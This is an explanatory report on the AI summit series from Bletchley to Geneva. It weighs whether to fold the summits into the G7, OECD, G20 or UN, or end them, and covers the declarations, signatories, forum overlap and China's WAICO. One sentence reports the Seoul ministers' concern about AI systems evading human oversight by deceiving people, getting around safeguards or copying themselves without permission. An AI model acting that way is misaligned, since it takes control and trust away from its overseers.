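# Should the AI summits be merged into the G7, OECD, G20 or UN, or ended?

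## What are the AI summits, and what would merging or ending them mean?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government and ministers discuss artificial intelligence with the companies that build it, researchers and civil society groups. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates will host the next two. The G7, the OECD, the G20 and the United Nations also work on AI, and the subjects these forums cover overlap. Governments therefore have to decide whether to merge the summits into one of those forums, keep them for a narrower purpose, or end them.

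The summits began with a narrow subject, *advanced AI* (or frontier AI). *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) defines this as general-purpose or specialised systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most powerful ones of the day. The memo is for the officials who plan the summits. Its authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and negotiated for Britain before Seoul, and two employees of Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose systems the summits discuss. These ties are a reason to discount the memo's praise of the early summits, but hardly its account of how the series runs.

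### The summits and their hosts

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union, the United States and China among them, and all signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Governments also commissioned an expert assessment of those risks, now the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.
- Seoul, South Korea, May 2024. South Korea and Britain ran this one together, with a day for ministers and a video meeting for leaders. AI companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about managing the risks of their own most capable systems, and governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI, in a network.
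- Paris, France, February 2025. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, describes a turn away from safety and towards investment and adoption, with several funding pledges and deals.
- New Delhi, India, February 2026. The Indian hosts put development and the Global South first. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the governments that endorsed the closing declaration included those of the United States, China, Britain and Russia.
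- Geneva, Switzerland, 21–22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", as the Swiss communications office announced in BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).
- United Arab Emirates, 2028. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

The theme has changed with the host each time, and the agenda is now far wider than the one at Bletchley.

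### A series without an owner

No government or organisation owns the summit series. It has no treaty, membership list or permanent office, and attending one summit gives a country no right to attend the next. Velasco and colleagues call it a forum for dialogue and consensus-building rather than an institution with authority to take decisions, and they note that the host has typically set both the guest list and the agenda. The attendance figures support this. Britain sent 28 invitations in 2023, and the same 28 participants came to Seoul. France expected more than 90 countries, and about 118 took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

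Switzerland's bid for 2027 is the best record of how hosts are chosen. Two federal departments, UVEK (which covers communications) and EDA (foreign affairs), prepared the bid, and their draft cabinet papers from 2025 are public under the title *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), "hosting an AI summit in Switzerland". The departments found that hosts are named by custom rather than by formal procedure. The previous, current and next hosts consult one another in an informal trio, or troika, and the country holding the current summit has a say in who follows. They concluded that India would choose the 2027 host.

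Switzerland lobbied India for the right to host the 2027 summit. No rule gave the other participating governments a vote. A Swiss minister had signalled interest as early as the Bletchley summit, and Swiss officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced the cabinet's intention in June 2025. The Swiss then co-chaired one of India's preparatory working groups, planned a joint event at Davos and budgeted CHF 130,000 for the "application process", which included a stand at the New Delhi summit. Other countries also wanted to host in 2027, and in December 2025 the Swiss departments UVEK and EDA still had no official answer and expected one only shortly before the New Delhi summit opened. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva;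 UAE in 2028* reported that the Swiss president announced at that summit, in February 2026, that Geneva would host, and that Prime Minister Narendra Modi confirmed it.

The other condition was funding. The two departments planned on about CHF 5 million, compared with roughly CHF 43 million for Britain's summit and CHF 11 million for France's, and in mid-2025 they were about CHF 2 million short. They told the cabinet that Switzerland would not hold the summit unless the gap was filled by the end of the year. Cantons, companies, foundations and universities then pledged CHF 2.5 million. By August 2026 the expected cost had risen to around CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That month the cabinet also set the summit's two priorities and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the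 physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate to coordinate the summit. One national government made these decisions about an event that more than a hundred countries may attend.

No body can therefore vote to merge the summits into another forum or to end them. A merger would depend on separate choices. The next hosts would have to withdraw or declare their summit the last, nobody else would offer to host, and another forum would have to agree by its own procedure to take on the work. The troika, currently India, Switzerland and the Emirates, comes closest to an authority, but it cannot stop a fourth government from sending out invitations. By contrast, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that began work in 2020, had a formal structure from the start. When its members joined it to the OECD's AI work in 2024, there was a membership to consult and an organisation to hand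 over.

### The forums that could take over

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders act by consensus, and its presidency rotates in a fixed order. It has no permanent secretariat, only a small team that changes with each presidency. It relies on the OECD to run company reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's guidelines and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

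The OECD is a treaty organisation of mostly rich democracies. Its members decide by consensus and fund a large permanent staff in Paris. China is not a member. GPAI, which the OECD now hosts, also includes some non-member governments, such as India's.

The G20 includes 19 large economies, among them the United States and China, plus the European Union and the African Union. It also needs consensus. It has no secretariat, so three successive presidencies work together to hand business on, and the OECD does much of the supporting work. Velasco and colleagues note that this arrangement is controversial.

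The United Nations has 193 member states, a permanent Secretariat and a General Assembly that can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its new AI forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. It produces summaries of the discussion instead of a text that governments negotiate.

### What "merging" or "ending" can mean

People use both words loosely, and the arrangements behind them differ a good deal in what they would cost and what would survive.

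In *absorption*, another forum takes over the summits' subject and the separate series stops. For example, the G7 could put advanced AI on its leaders' agenda every year, and the countries due to host future summits could drop their plans. The receiving forum's membership and procedures would then determine who takes part and what the talks produce.

Under *co-location*, a much milder option, the summit keeps its own host, guest list and declaration but takes place next to another forum's meeting. The 2027 Geneva summit, for example, will run back to back with AI for Good, the yearly event of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Co-location saves ministers a trip and saves the host money, but it gives neither meeting authority over the other.

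A third option is to keep the summits and give them *borrowed staff* from an existing organisation, who would keep the records, track the promises and help each new host, much as the OECD does for GPAI. Velasco and colleagues point out that this would reverse the usual order, in which governments sign a treaty, the treaty creates an office and the office convenes the meetings, as with the yearly UN climate conferences. Here the meetings came first, so governments would have to negotiate over an office for a series that already has habits and expectations. Placing the secretariat at an organisation that excludes China could also reduce Chinese trust in the summits.

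Governments could also keep all the forums and agree on a *division of labour*, with each covering a different part of the field. Velasco and colleagues propose a version of this with two tracks. In the first, a core group of about 16 participants, including China, the United States and the European Union, would use the summits to negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies present. The second, open to many more countries, would cover public-interest uses of AI, while the UN's dialogue would deal with AI governance more broadly. The plan depends more on restraint from hosts than on new institutions, but hosts pay for these events partly to showcase their own priorities. The Swiss departments, for example, said openly that their summit should present Switzerland as a strong location for AI innovation.

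In a *planned ending*, a host announces that its summit is the last and names successors to publish the International AI Safety Report, check whether companies keep the Seoul commitments, and convene the network of safety institutes. The troika would be the natural group to arrange this. The successors would have to be willing and likely to last. The UN's AI bodies face a review, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028, at which member states could strengthen them or shut them down.

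The summits could *lapse* without anyone deciding to end them. If no government offered to host one year, the series would stop, with its promises still outstanding and nobody responsible for them. This does not look close, because hosts are in place through 2028 and several countries competed to host in 2027. But the Swiss papers show how easily the series could be left without a willing host, and 2029 has no host yet.

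### Five tests for any home

Whatever governments choose, the subject has to live somewhere, and five questions help to compare the candidates.

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems, so an agreement on advanced AI that left out either country would cover only part of the problem. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. To keep both involved, Velasco and colleagues recommend holding the summits in neutral countries.

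There is a case for including the companies that build advanced AI, because they hold the technical knowledge and would have to change what they do. The companies themselves made the Seoul commitments, which a meeting of diplomats alone could not have produced. The case against including them is that rule-making belongs to states and that a company with a seat will use it to soften the rules. As a compromise, the memo proposes observer status for companies if only countries can be members.

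Would advanced AI stay on the agenda if the summits were merged or ended? In early 2025, Velasco and colleagues argued that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. The UN's dialogue did not exist then, so the claim needs rechecking. Still, a forum attended by every relevant government can spend its two days on AI applications in farming and tourism.

It also matters whether the forum can follow up its promises and meets often enough. At Seoul, governments got companies to agree to present their risk-management frameworks in Paris, so the next summit served as the deadline. This works only if the next summit comes soon and someone remembers what the last one agreed. The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, and sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. The memo's preferred schedule is a yearly summit with a smaller technical meeting in between.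 Oweke, who is not an advocate for the summits, judges that the effects of their declarations and pledges remain "uneven and unclear at best".

The last question is whether the countries left out accept the result. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains that many of them believe rich countries wrote the rules on tax and debt without them, and that those rules have been very hard to correct since. They want a say in AI rules before those also become hard to change. UVEK and EDA observed that industrial states had dominated the first three summits and that few representatives of the Global South, apart from India's, had come to Paris. Attendance in New Delhi was much broader. Velasco and colleagues warn, though, that the more governments take part, the harder it is to agree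 on anything specific, so a forum that does well on this question will often do badly on the previous one.

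## Have the summits lost their original purpose?

The subject of the summits changed as the guest list grew. Governments issued at least one joint declaration at each of the four summits, and these texts are the best record of what they were willing to sign.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The summits' original concerns appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which singled out frontier AI as a source of particular risks. Its signatories said that people might deliberately misuse a powerful system, or that its developers might fail to keep it acting as humans intend, a problem researchers call alignment. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. They accepted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

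The signatories committed to fairly little in response. Governments would identify the risks they shared, and build and maintain a common scientific understanding of them as AI capabilities increased. Each country would also develop its own policies in proportion to the risk, with more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test dangerous capabilities, and public bodies able to do the testing. They accepted that national approaches would differ. They set no limit on any AI system, and the only date in the text is 2024, when they promised to meet again.

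Much of what later hosts emphasised is also in the Bletchley Declaration. It begins with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and the climate, then covers bias and privacy, and calls for help for developing countries. The signatories also promised to work through "existing international fora", with future summits as one channel among several. A later summit on development was therefore consistent with the declaration, as is a proposal to hand the work to another body. But the two-point agenda, the part that committed governments to act, was entirely about frontier AI.

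The discussions at the summit were more ambitious than the declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people took part, and on the second day a number of countries and leading developers agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. Participants also discussed whether to turn voluntary promises into law, whether developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and whether governments should test models during training. They agreed to return to these questions at the summits in South Korea and France.

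They disagreed on priorities, though. Some argued that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality were as urgent as frontier risks, and many wanted governments to tackle both at once. The demand for a wider agenda therefore dates from the first summit.

### From safety to action to impact

South Korea and Britain dropped "safety" from the name of the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, and made safety, innovation and inclusivity its equal goals. The summit's texts, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), have long passages on access to AI for small firms, low-power chips, digital literacy and cultural diversity.

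On the dangers of frontier AI, however, the ministers' declaration at Seoul is more detailed than any other in the series, including Bletchley's. The ministers worried about systems that could give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They undertook to work out thresholds beyond which a system's risks would be severe unless reduced, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

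France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, written shortly before the summit opened, lists five workstreams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was now one topic within trust. Velasco predicted that senior officials would be unable to engage deeply with so many subjects, and that promises on different topics would pile up until nobody could keep track of them.

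The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) opens with the UN's development goals and the digital divide between rich and poor countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the signatories agreed to launch a platform for public-interest AI, do more on AI's environmental impact and set up a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The risk thresholds promised at Seoul are not on that list. The signatories did promise to make AI "safe", but only in a list with transparent, secure and trustworthy, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it judged that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

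India's AI Impact Summit had seven themes, which the hosts called chakras: skills, access for disadvantaged groups, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth. The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In the nearest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", governments noted that it remained important to understand the security aspects better and recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short document. Governments mostly just "take note" of charters, playbooks and platforms that participants had prepared, which commits them to nothing.

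### Who signed, and who refused

| Summit and text | Countries taking part | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 and the EU | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 10 and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | At least 28 and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
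| Paris, 2025 | More than 100 | 57 to 61, depending on the count | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 118 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States, Britain and China all signed the first and last summit declarations, but each of the two in between lacked at least one of their signatures. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China took part in the ministers' talks at Seoul but did not join the agreement. The most specific summit text on frontier risk was therefore agreed without China, one of the two countries that matter most to it.

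At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. A British government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave a member of the House of Lords the same reasons in nearly the same words. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

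Not everyone found this explanation convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention national security, and by then the United States was willing to sign as well. The official explanation does not account for both decisions, though this does not prove that Britain was following Washington in Paris.

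The American government gave no formal reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS heard that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public evidence of the government's reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, which appears in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that restricting the technology now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He wanted international rules that encouraged the development of AI. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

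One government said it refused because the text was too weak on security, and the other refused because the text included too much besides growth. Neither objected that the summit had dropped the risk thresholds from Seoul.

The New Delhi text attracted far more signatures. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), it was expected on a Friday but came out late on the Saturday. Its signatories include Iran, Cuba and the United States. Such a broad group most likely signed because the declaration asks almost nothing of anyone. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of agreement on advanced AI, which the declaration does not cover.

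### Missed opportunity or overdue correction?

The Paris summit dismayed many people who had welcomed the one at Bletchley. CSIS reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign a declaration it considered vague and unambitious. These critics argued that AI capabilities and risks had grown enormously since Bletchley, while leaders had preferred to talk about investment. They had a point about the priorities, since France left the summit with investment pledges of more than €109 billion. Safety researchers did meet in Paris, but mostly at the roughly 100 side events.

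Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three scholars at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, used the same phrase to make a different complaint in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. They welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on AI safety but were disappointed by the lack of progress on governance, so going back to the Bletchley agenda would satisfy Amodei but not them.

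The hosts saw the wider agenda as the purpose of their summits. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron called for just and open access to AI for the whole planet and rejected "any subjugation" by the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). Unlike Vance, he defended the need for rules. The Indian government took up the theme of access a year later. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), published in the government magazine New India Samachar, summed up the Indian approach as "AI for All". Both governments had an interest in presenting their summits this way, because each was promoting its own AI industry.

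Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Business groups and advocates for poorer countries thus both welcomed the change, but wanted quite different things from it.

The response from civil society in the global South is the most useful test of the "overdue correction" view, because these groups were neither hosts nor investors. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in technology, and the Indian Centre for Communications Governance brought close to 50 academics and campaigners to New Delhi, mostly from developing countries. The Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes the series as moving "from safety, to action, to impact" and welcomes the wider participation. But it does not ask for safety to be dropped, and safety and trust were among the subjects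 of the Initiative's own events. The Initiative wanted a correction in who got to speak, which a summit could make while keeping advanced AI on the agenda.

Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, describes the New Delhi summit as a participant from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. Speakers often raised language, she writes, since most AI work so far has been in English, which fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak. She also heard so much talk of cooperation and shared tools that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to Bletchley. Her account suggests that the mood was better than in Paris, but her examples concern wider adoption of AI and shared resources, so they don't show a return to Bletchley's subject. Fortune's reporter found more mixed feelings, and judged the week strong on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

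### Done, moved or neglected?

People who say the summits' purpose has faded may mean that governments have finished the task, that another body has taken it over, or that governments have abandoned it while the danger grew. Each claim would lead to a different decision about the summits' future.

The summits have arguably achieved part of their original purpose. Bletchley's signatories wanted a shared scientific account of frontier risks and public bodies able to test the systems. The International AI Safety Report now provides that account, and several governments have set up testing institutes. But the signatories undertook to keep their understanding current as capabilities increased, and that work has no natural end because each new generation of systems advances the frontier. The harder questions also remain open. Participants at Bletchley promised to return to mandatory rules and proof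 of safety before deployment, and ministers at Seoul promised proposals on thresholds. The New Delhi Declaration contains nothing on any of these.

The second reading fits the technical work fairly well. Scientists and testing institutes can keep working between summits whatever heads of government put in a declaration, and CSIS found the discussion of safety in Paris lively, though far from the main focus. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits because of the lack of tangible results. They preferred to focus on work already under way at the UN and in the Global Partnership on AI.

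There is much weaker evidence that the political work has moved. A government that wanted to transfer the subject would normally name the new home, but the New Delhi text refers only generally to complementing "existing international and other initiatives". It is also unclear whether the UN's member states want to take over the Bletchley agenda. The organisers of the first Global Dialogue, held in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first.

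The texts give most support to the third reading, at least for what governments negotiate with one another. Between Seoul and New Delhi, they went from describing specific dangers and promising thresholds to leaving out the word "risk". Velasco and colleagues, in a July 2026 update to their memo on the summits' future, write that frontier capabilities have advanced rapidly, and they warn against letting wider public engagement crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio is one of the authors, so they are hardly neutral about the importance of that work, but the advance in capabilities is not seriously in dispute. It is harder to establish how much the risk has grown, because that also depends on the safeguards that companies and governments have put in place.

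Declarations record only what their signatories could agree to publish, and governments may do a great deal at home that they never mention at a summit, so neglect of a subject in the declarations does not show neglect everywhere. The Trump administration was not the only cause of the change, since France had already reduced safety to part of one workstream before Vance spoke. Each host's control of the agenda made the change easy, but nearly all the governments that signed at Seoul later endorsed a text in New Delhi that dropped their own commitments. Those governments make up much of the membership of the G7, the OECD and the G20, so moving the summits into one of those forums would not bring advanced AI back onto the agenda unless the governments there wanted it back.

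## How much do the AI forums duplicate one another, and does it matter?

People who want to merge the summits into another forum usually argue that other forums already do the same work, and they are partly right. Several forums discuss the same subjects, the same people attend many of them, and governments and companies sometimes make the same promise twice. These overlaps cause different problems, and a merger would solve only some of them.

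The table compares the five forums described so far with AI for Good, which the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) runs, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026.

| Forum | Members | Subject | Role of companies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites: 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, about 118 countries in New Delhi | Advanced AI at first, now AI in general | Take part, and signed their own commitments at Seoul | Voluntary declarations, company promises, an expert report |
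| G7 | 7 countries and the EU | Advanced AI through the Hiroshima process; child safety, supply chains and infrastructure in 2026 | Guests of the host | Leaders' declarations, a code of conduct for developers |
| OECD, including GPAI | Mostly rich democracies; GPAI adds others | AI policy in general, including incidents | Business experts help to lead GPAI working groups | Principles, company reporting, shared definitions |
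| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The world economy, with AI as one topic | Small | Principles and joint statements |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | AI opportunities, the AI divide, safety, human rights | Take part alongside civil society and academics | Summaries, with no negotiated text |
| AI for Good | An open conference; about 50 UN agencies are partners | Uses of AI, testing, security, infrastructure | Executives sit on a commission with heads of state | Workshops, standards work, partnerships |
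| WAICO | 38 signatories by November 2026; no G7 country among the founders | Development, shared technology, national strategies | Not yet clear | A treaty organisation whose programmes are still to come |

No two rows match in every column. The G7 and the OECD come closest, but they work together instead of competing. The role of companies once set the summits apart but is now less distinctive. France seated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and four other large AI companies with the G7 leaders at a working lunch in Évian in June 2026. Two weeks later the ITU helped launch the AI for Good commission, in which company executives sit with heads of state. The fullest account of that summer, from Brookings, mentions no company commitments like Seoul's from either the lunch or the commission.

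### Same subjects

Protecting children from AI came up at two forums within three weeks. G7 leaders adopted a declaration on it at Évian, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a pledge on it when he opened the Global Dialogue on 6 July. The UN's Scientific Panel is also preparing a brief on the subject. Work on testing AI systems overlaps too. In addition to the network of safety institutes that began at Seoul, an AI for Good workshop worked on benchmarks on 8 July, and a Chinese research academy launched an international initiative to pool testing resources. Help for countries that lack skills and computing power is on almost every agenda.

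WAICO's members may soon add to the duplication. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iran's representatives proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 and holds its own summit on the subject.

Much of this repetition does little harm. A G7 declaration, a UN pledge and a scientific brief on child safety serve different purposes, and more than one of them may be useful. Repetition does more harm when each forum defines the same thing differently. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that the number of technical standards for AI from the ITU and other international standards organisations rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. Yet these bodies had not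 agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". A regulator therefore cannot assume that a system certified as safe under one standard would pass another.

Incident reporting could become similarly fragmented. G7 governments discussed sharing reports of AI incidents at Évian, the OECD has its own system for classifying them, and the advisory body wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents at a UN dialogue. If each forum collects different facts, nobody will be able to add up the results. Merging the summits into another forum would not solve this, because the summits neither write technical standards nor collect incident reports.

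### Same people

All four governments that have hosted an AI summit were at the G7 summit in Évian, Britain and France as members and India and South Korea as guests. Guterres spoke at the Paris summit, opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva and was in Shanghai ten days later when governments signed the WAICO agreement. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. Anthropic, Google and Salesforce were on the guest list at Évian and have seats on the AI for Good commission.

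The overlap has some advantages, since people carry knowledge from one meeting to the next. At a closed discussion that Brookings helped run in July 2026, participants saw the forums converging on a common list of risks and partly credited the two expert reports.

Duplication matters because the forums compete for the attention of senior people in governments and companies. Velasco lists six other yearly events that expect them, including the G7 and G20 summits, the World Economic Forum and AI for Good. Nobody at that level can attend them all, so each new forum increases the chance that another gets a deputy. The United States, for instance, sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to speak at the first Global Dialogue. That may reflect Washington's view of the UN more than busy schedules, but a crowded calendar makes it easier for governments to send someone junior without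 causing offence.

### Same promises

The clearest case of duplicated promises involves the companies that build advanced AI. Under the G7's code of conduct, they should manage the risks of their systems and describe how they do it, and the Seoul commitments are much the same. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that sixteen companies signed at Seoul and pledged to have people attack their own systems to find weaknesses, to protect the files that contain their models, and to publish plans for severe risks before the Paris summit. After the deadline, a civil society tracker found that six had fully kept the commitments, four had partly kept them and six had fallen short.

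The overlap between the two schemes did not cause those failures, but it lets a company point to its report under one scheme when critics ask about the other, and it leaves no organisation with the job of comparing them. Campaigners did the checking because the summits had no staff for it. A merger could help if the OECD took over both sets of promises and asked companies for a single report.

Governments repeat themselves more than companies do, mostly in general terms. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI appears in the title of a 2024 General Assembly resolution and as a theme of the Global Dialogue, and the Paris declaration used nearly the same words. A government can repeat the phrase without committing to anything new. The more specific promises are not repeated in this way. Brookings does not report any forum that summer taking up the risk thresholds that ministers promised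 at Seoul.

### The summer of 2026 for a small foreign ministry

| Dates in 2026 | City | Meeting | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | Évian | G7 summit | 3 |
| 6–7 July | Geneva | UN Global Dialogue | 2 |
| 6–10 July | Geneva | WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development | 5 |
| 7–10 July | Geneva | AI for Good | 4 |
| 17–20 July | Shanghai | World AI Conference, with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance | 4 |
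| 23–25 July | Shanghai | Digital and AI meetings of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum | 3 |

These six meetings took place in three cities over just under six weeks. Their lengths add up to 21 days, but they took up 15 calendar days because the Geneva meetings overlapped. Countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, also held a summit in Washington on 25–26 June.

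Most small countries could not attend everything on the list. The G7 invited only five outside governments to Évian, and most countries do not belong to APEC. That left a small African or Caribbean state with four meetings in two cities over nine days, or ten days if it sent someone to Shanghai early to sign the WAICO agreement. The Geneva week was the hardest, because all three meetings there ran at once on 7 July and one official could cover at most five of the week's eleven meeting-days. Many governments keep diplomats in Geneva, which saves on flights, but those diplomats also handle trade, health and refugees.

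Co-location also had a drawback in Geneva, where overlapping meetings forced small delegations to choose which to attend, while governments with large staffs could attend all of them.

The AI summit is not in the calendar because India had held it in February. Ending the summits would have spared a small ministry one trip to New Delhi that year but would not have lightened its busiest six weeks, so it would be an odd first step toward easing the load on small countries.

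### Who belongs to nothing

For many countries the bigger problem is being left out of the forums altogether. The UN advisory body checked which countries had joined a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, one declaration each from the G7 and GPAI, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the mostly Western group.

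The count of seven countries that joined all seven sampled texts is less informative than it looks, because one text came from the G7's own ministers and no country outside the G7 could have joined it. The count of 118 countries that joined none is more reliable, although it leaves out UN agreements, in which these countries do have a voice. Not all 118 were minor players in AI, since draft slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, put nine of them among the top 60 AI nations.

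Only 21 countries, most of them rich, had joined more than half of the sample. Complaints about too many forums therefore reflect the experience of these few countries, while many more have been trying to get into one.

The count dates from September 2024, and the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeated the seven-country figure a year later. A rough update is possible. In 2024, 75 countries belonged to at least one initiative and 118 belonged to none. In February 2026, 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so at least 15 of them came from the 118. Counting the declaration as an initiative would leave at most 103 countries outside. Counting WAICO could lower the number further. Only six African countries belonged to any of the sampled initiatives in 2024, and 13 had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026, so at least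 seven of these came from the excluded group. But endorsing the New Delhi Declaration commits a government to little, and WAICO has hardly begun work.

### Two clubs, one Chinese and one American

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a 13-point action plan on AI governance, according to an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system. Guterres still welcomed it, calling it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's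 *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. The number later reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* ("Russia became a co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization") on the Russian business site Клерк.ру. The site lists the planned work as sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, joint research and training, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

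Participants in the July discussion that Brookings reported called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They were wrong about Africa, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted ten African countries among the 29. They were closer to right about the West. In the autumn, The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted that no G7 or EU country had joined, but warned against dismissing WAICO as theatre, since it does not need formal authority to shape how countries use AI. One of the analysts in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, suggests that it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms. That seems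 right on the evidence so far, since a country that trains its officials in Shanghai and builds its services on Chinese models may adopt Chinese practices without signing any rule.

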